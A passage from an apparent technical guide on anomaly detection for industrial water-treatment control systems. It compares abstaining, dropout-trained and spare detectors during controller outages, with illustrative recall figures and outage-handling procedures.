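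Testers can use a removal test to decide when the detector should abstain. For each outage, the tester lists the attacks that the detector no longer catches reliably, and the software shows those attacks as unmonitored while the outage lasts. This is much better than abstaining whenever any data is missing, which would mean abstaining more than a fifth of the time on the ProvICS test rig.

If the software abstains only during outages, detection on complete data is unaffected, but abstaining takes up staff time. If sending someone to the site costs $500 and an undetected attack costs $1 million, a visit is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above one in 2,000, provided that the visitor would recognise the attack.

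That condition is easy to overlook. At the Polish heat and power plant, people on site mistook the attack for a contractor's error. An intruder could also cause repeated outages until the staff stopped responding or had nobody left to send.

### A plant that expects to lose one controller

Take a plant with SWaT's layout whose stage 2 controller fails four times a year, for six hours each time. Suppose its removal tests give these results, with every threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate:

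| Option | Recall, complete data | Recall, controller missing |
|---|---|---|
| Current detector with the plant's fill | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| One detector trained with controller dropout | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Current detector plus a spare for this outage | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Controller dropout more than doubles recall during the outage, but the controller is missing for only 24 hours a year. If attacks came at random times, overall recall would fall from 0.898 to 0.880, because dropout slightly lowers recall the rest of the year. Dropout would raise overall recall only if more than about 5% of attacks happened during an outage. An intruder who can silence the controller could easily push the share above 5%.

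The spare detector is the better choice here because it avoids the trade-off. The telemetry alarm comes first because it shows when to switch detectors. The spare must leave out every feature that depends on the stage 2 controller. These make up 100 of the 460 features described earlier, including the water balance of the stage 1 tank.

The software can switch to the spare as soon as the alarm confirms the outage, but it should switch back only when the full detector's averaged features no longer contain fill values.

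Stage 2 adds chemicals to the water, and the spare may well miss an attack on the dosing. If the removal test confirms this, the outage procedure should include having someone read the instruments at the tank or take a water sample. For the other five controllers, which rarely fail, single-sensor checks may be enough until the fault records justify more spares. The same checks can cover the loss of two controllers at once, with staff inspecting whatever the checks can't monitor.

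Before relying on the spare detector, the tester should run attacks on the other stages while the stage 2 controller is silent, including attacks that use false readings. Once the spare is in service, operators should treat each silence as a possible attack until maintenance records or an inspection explain it, because an intruder who knows about the spare has a reason to silence the controller and trigger the switch.
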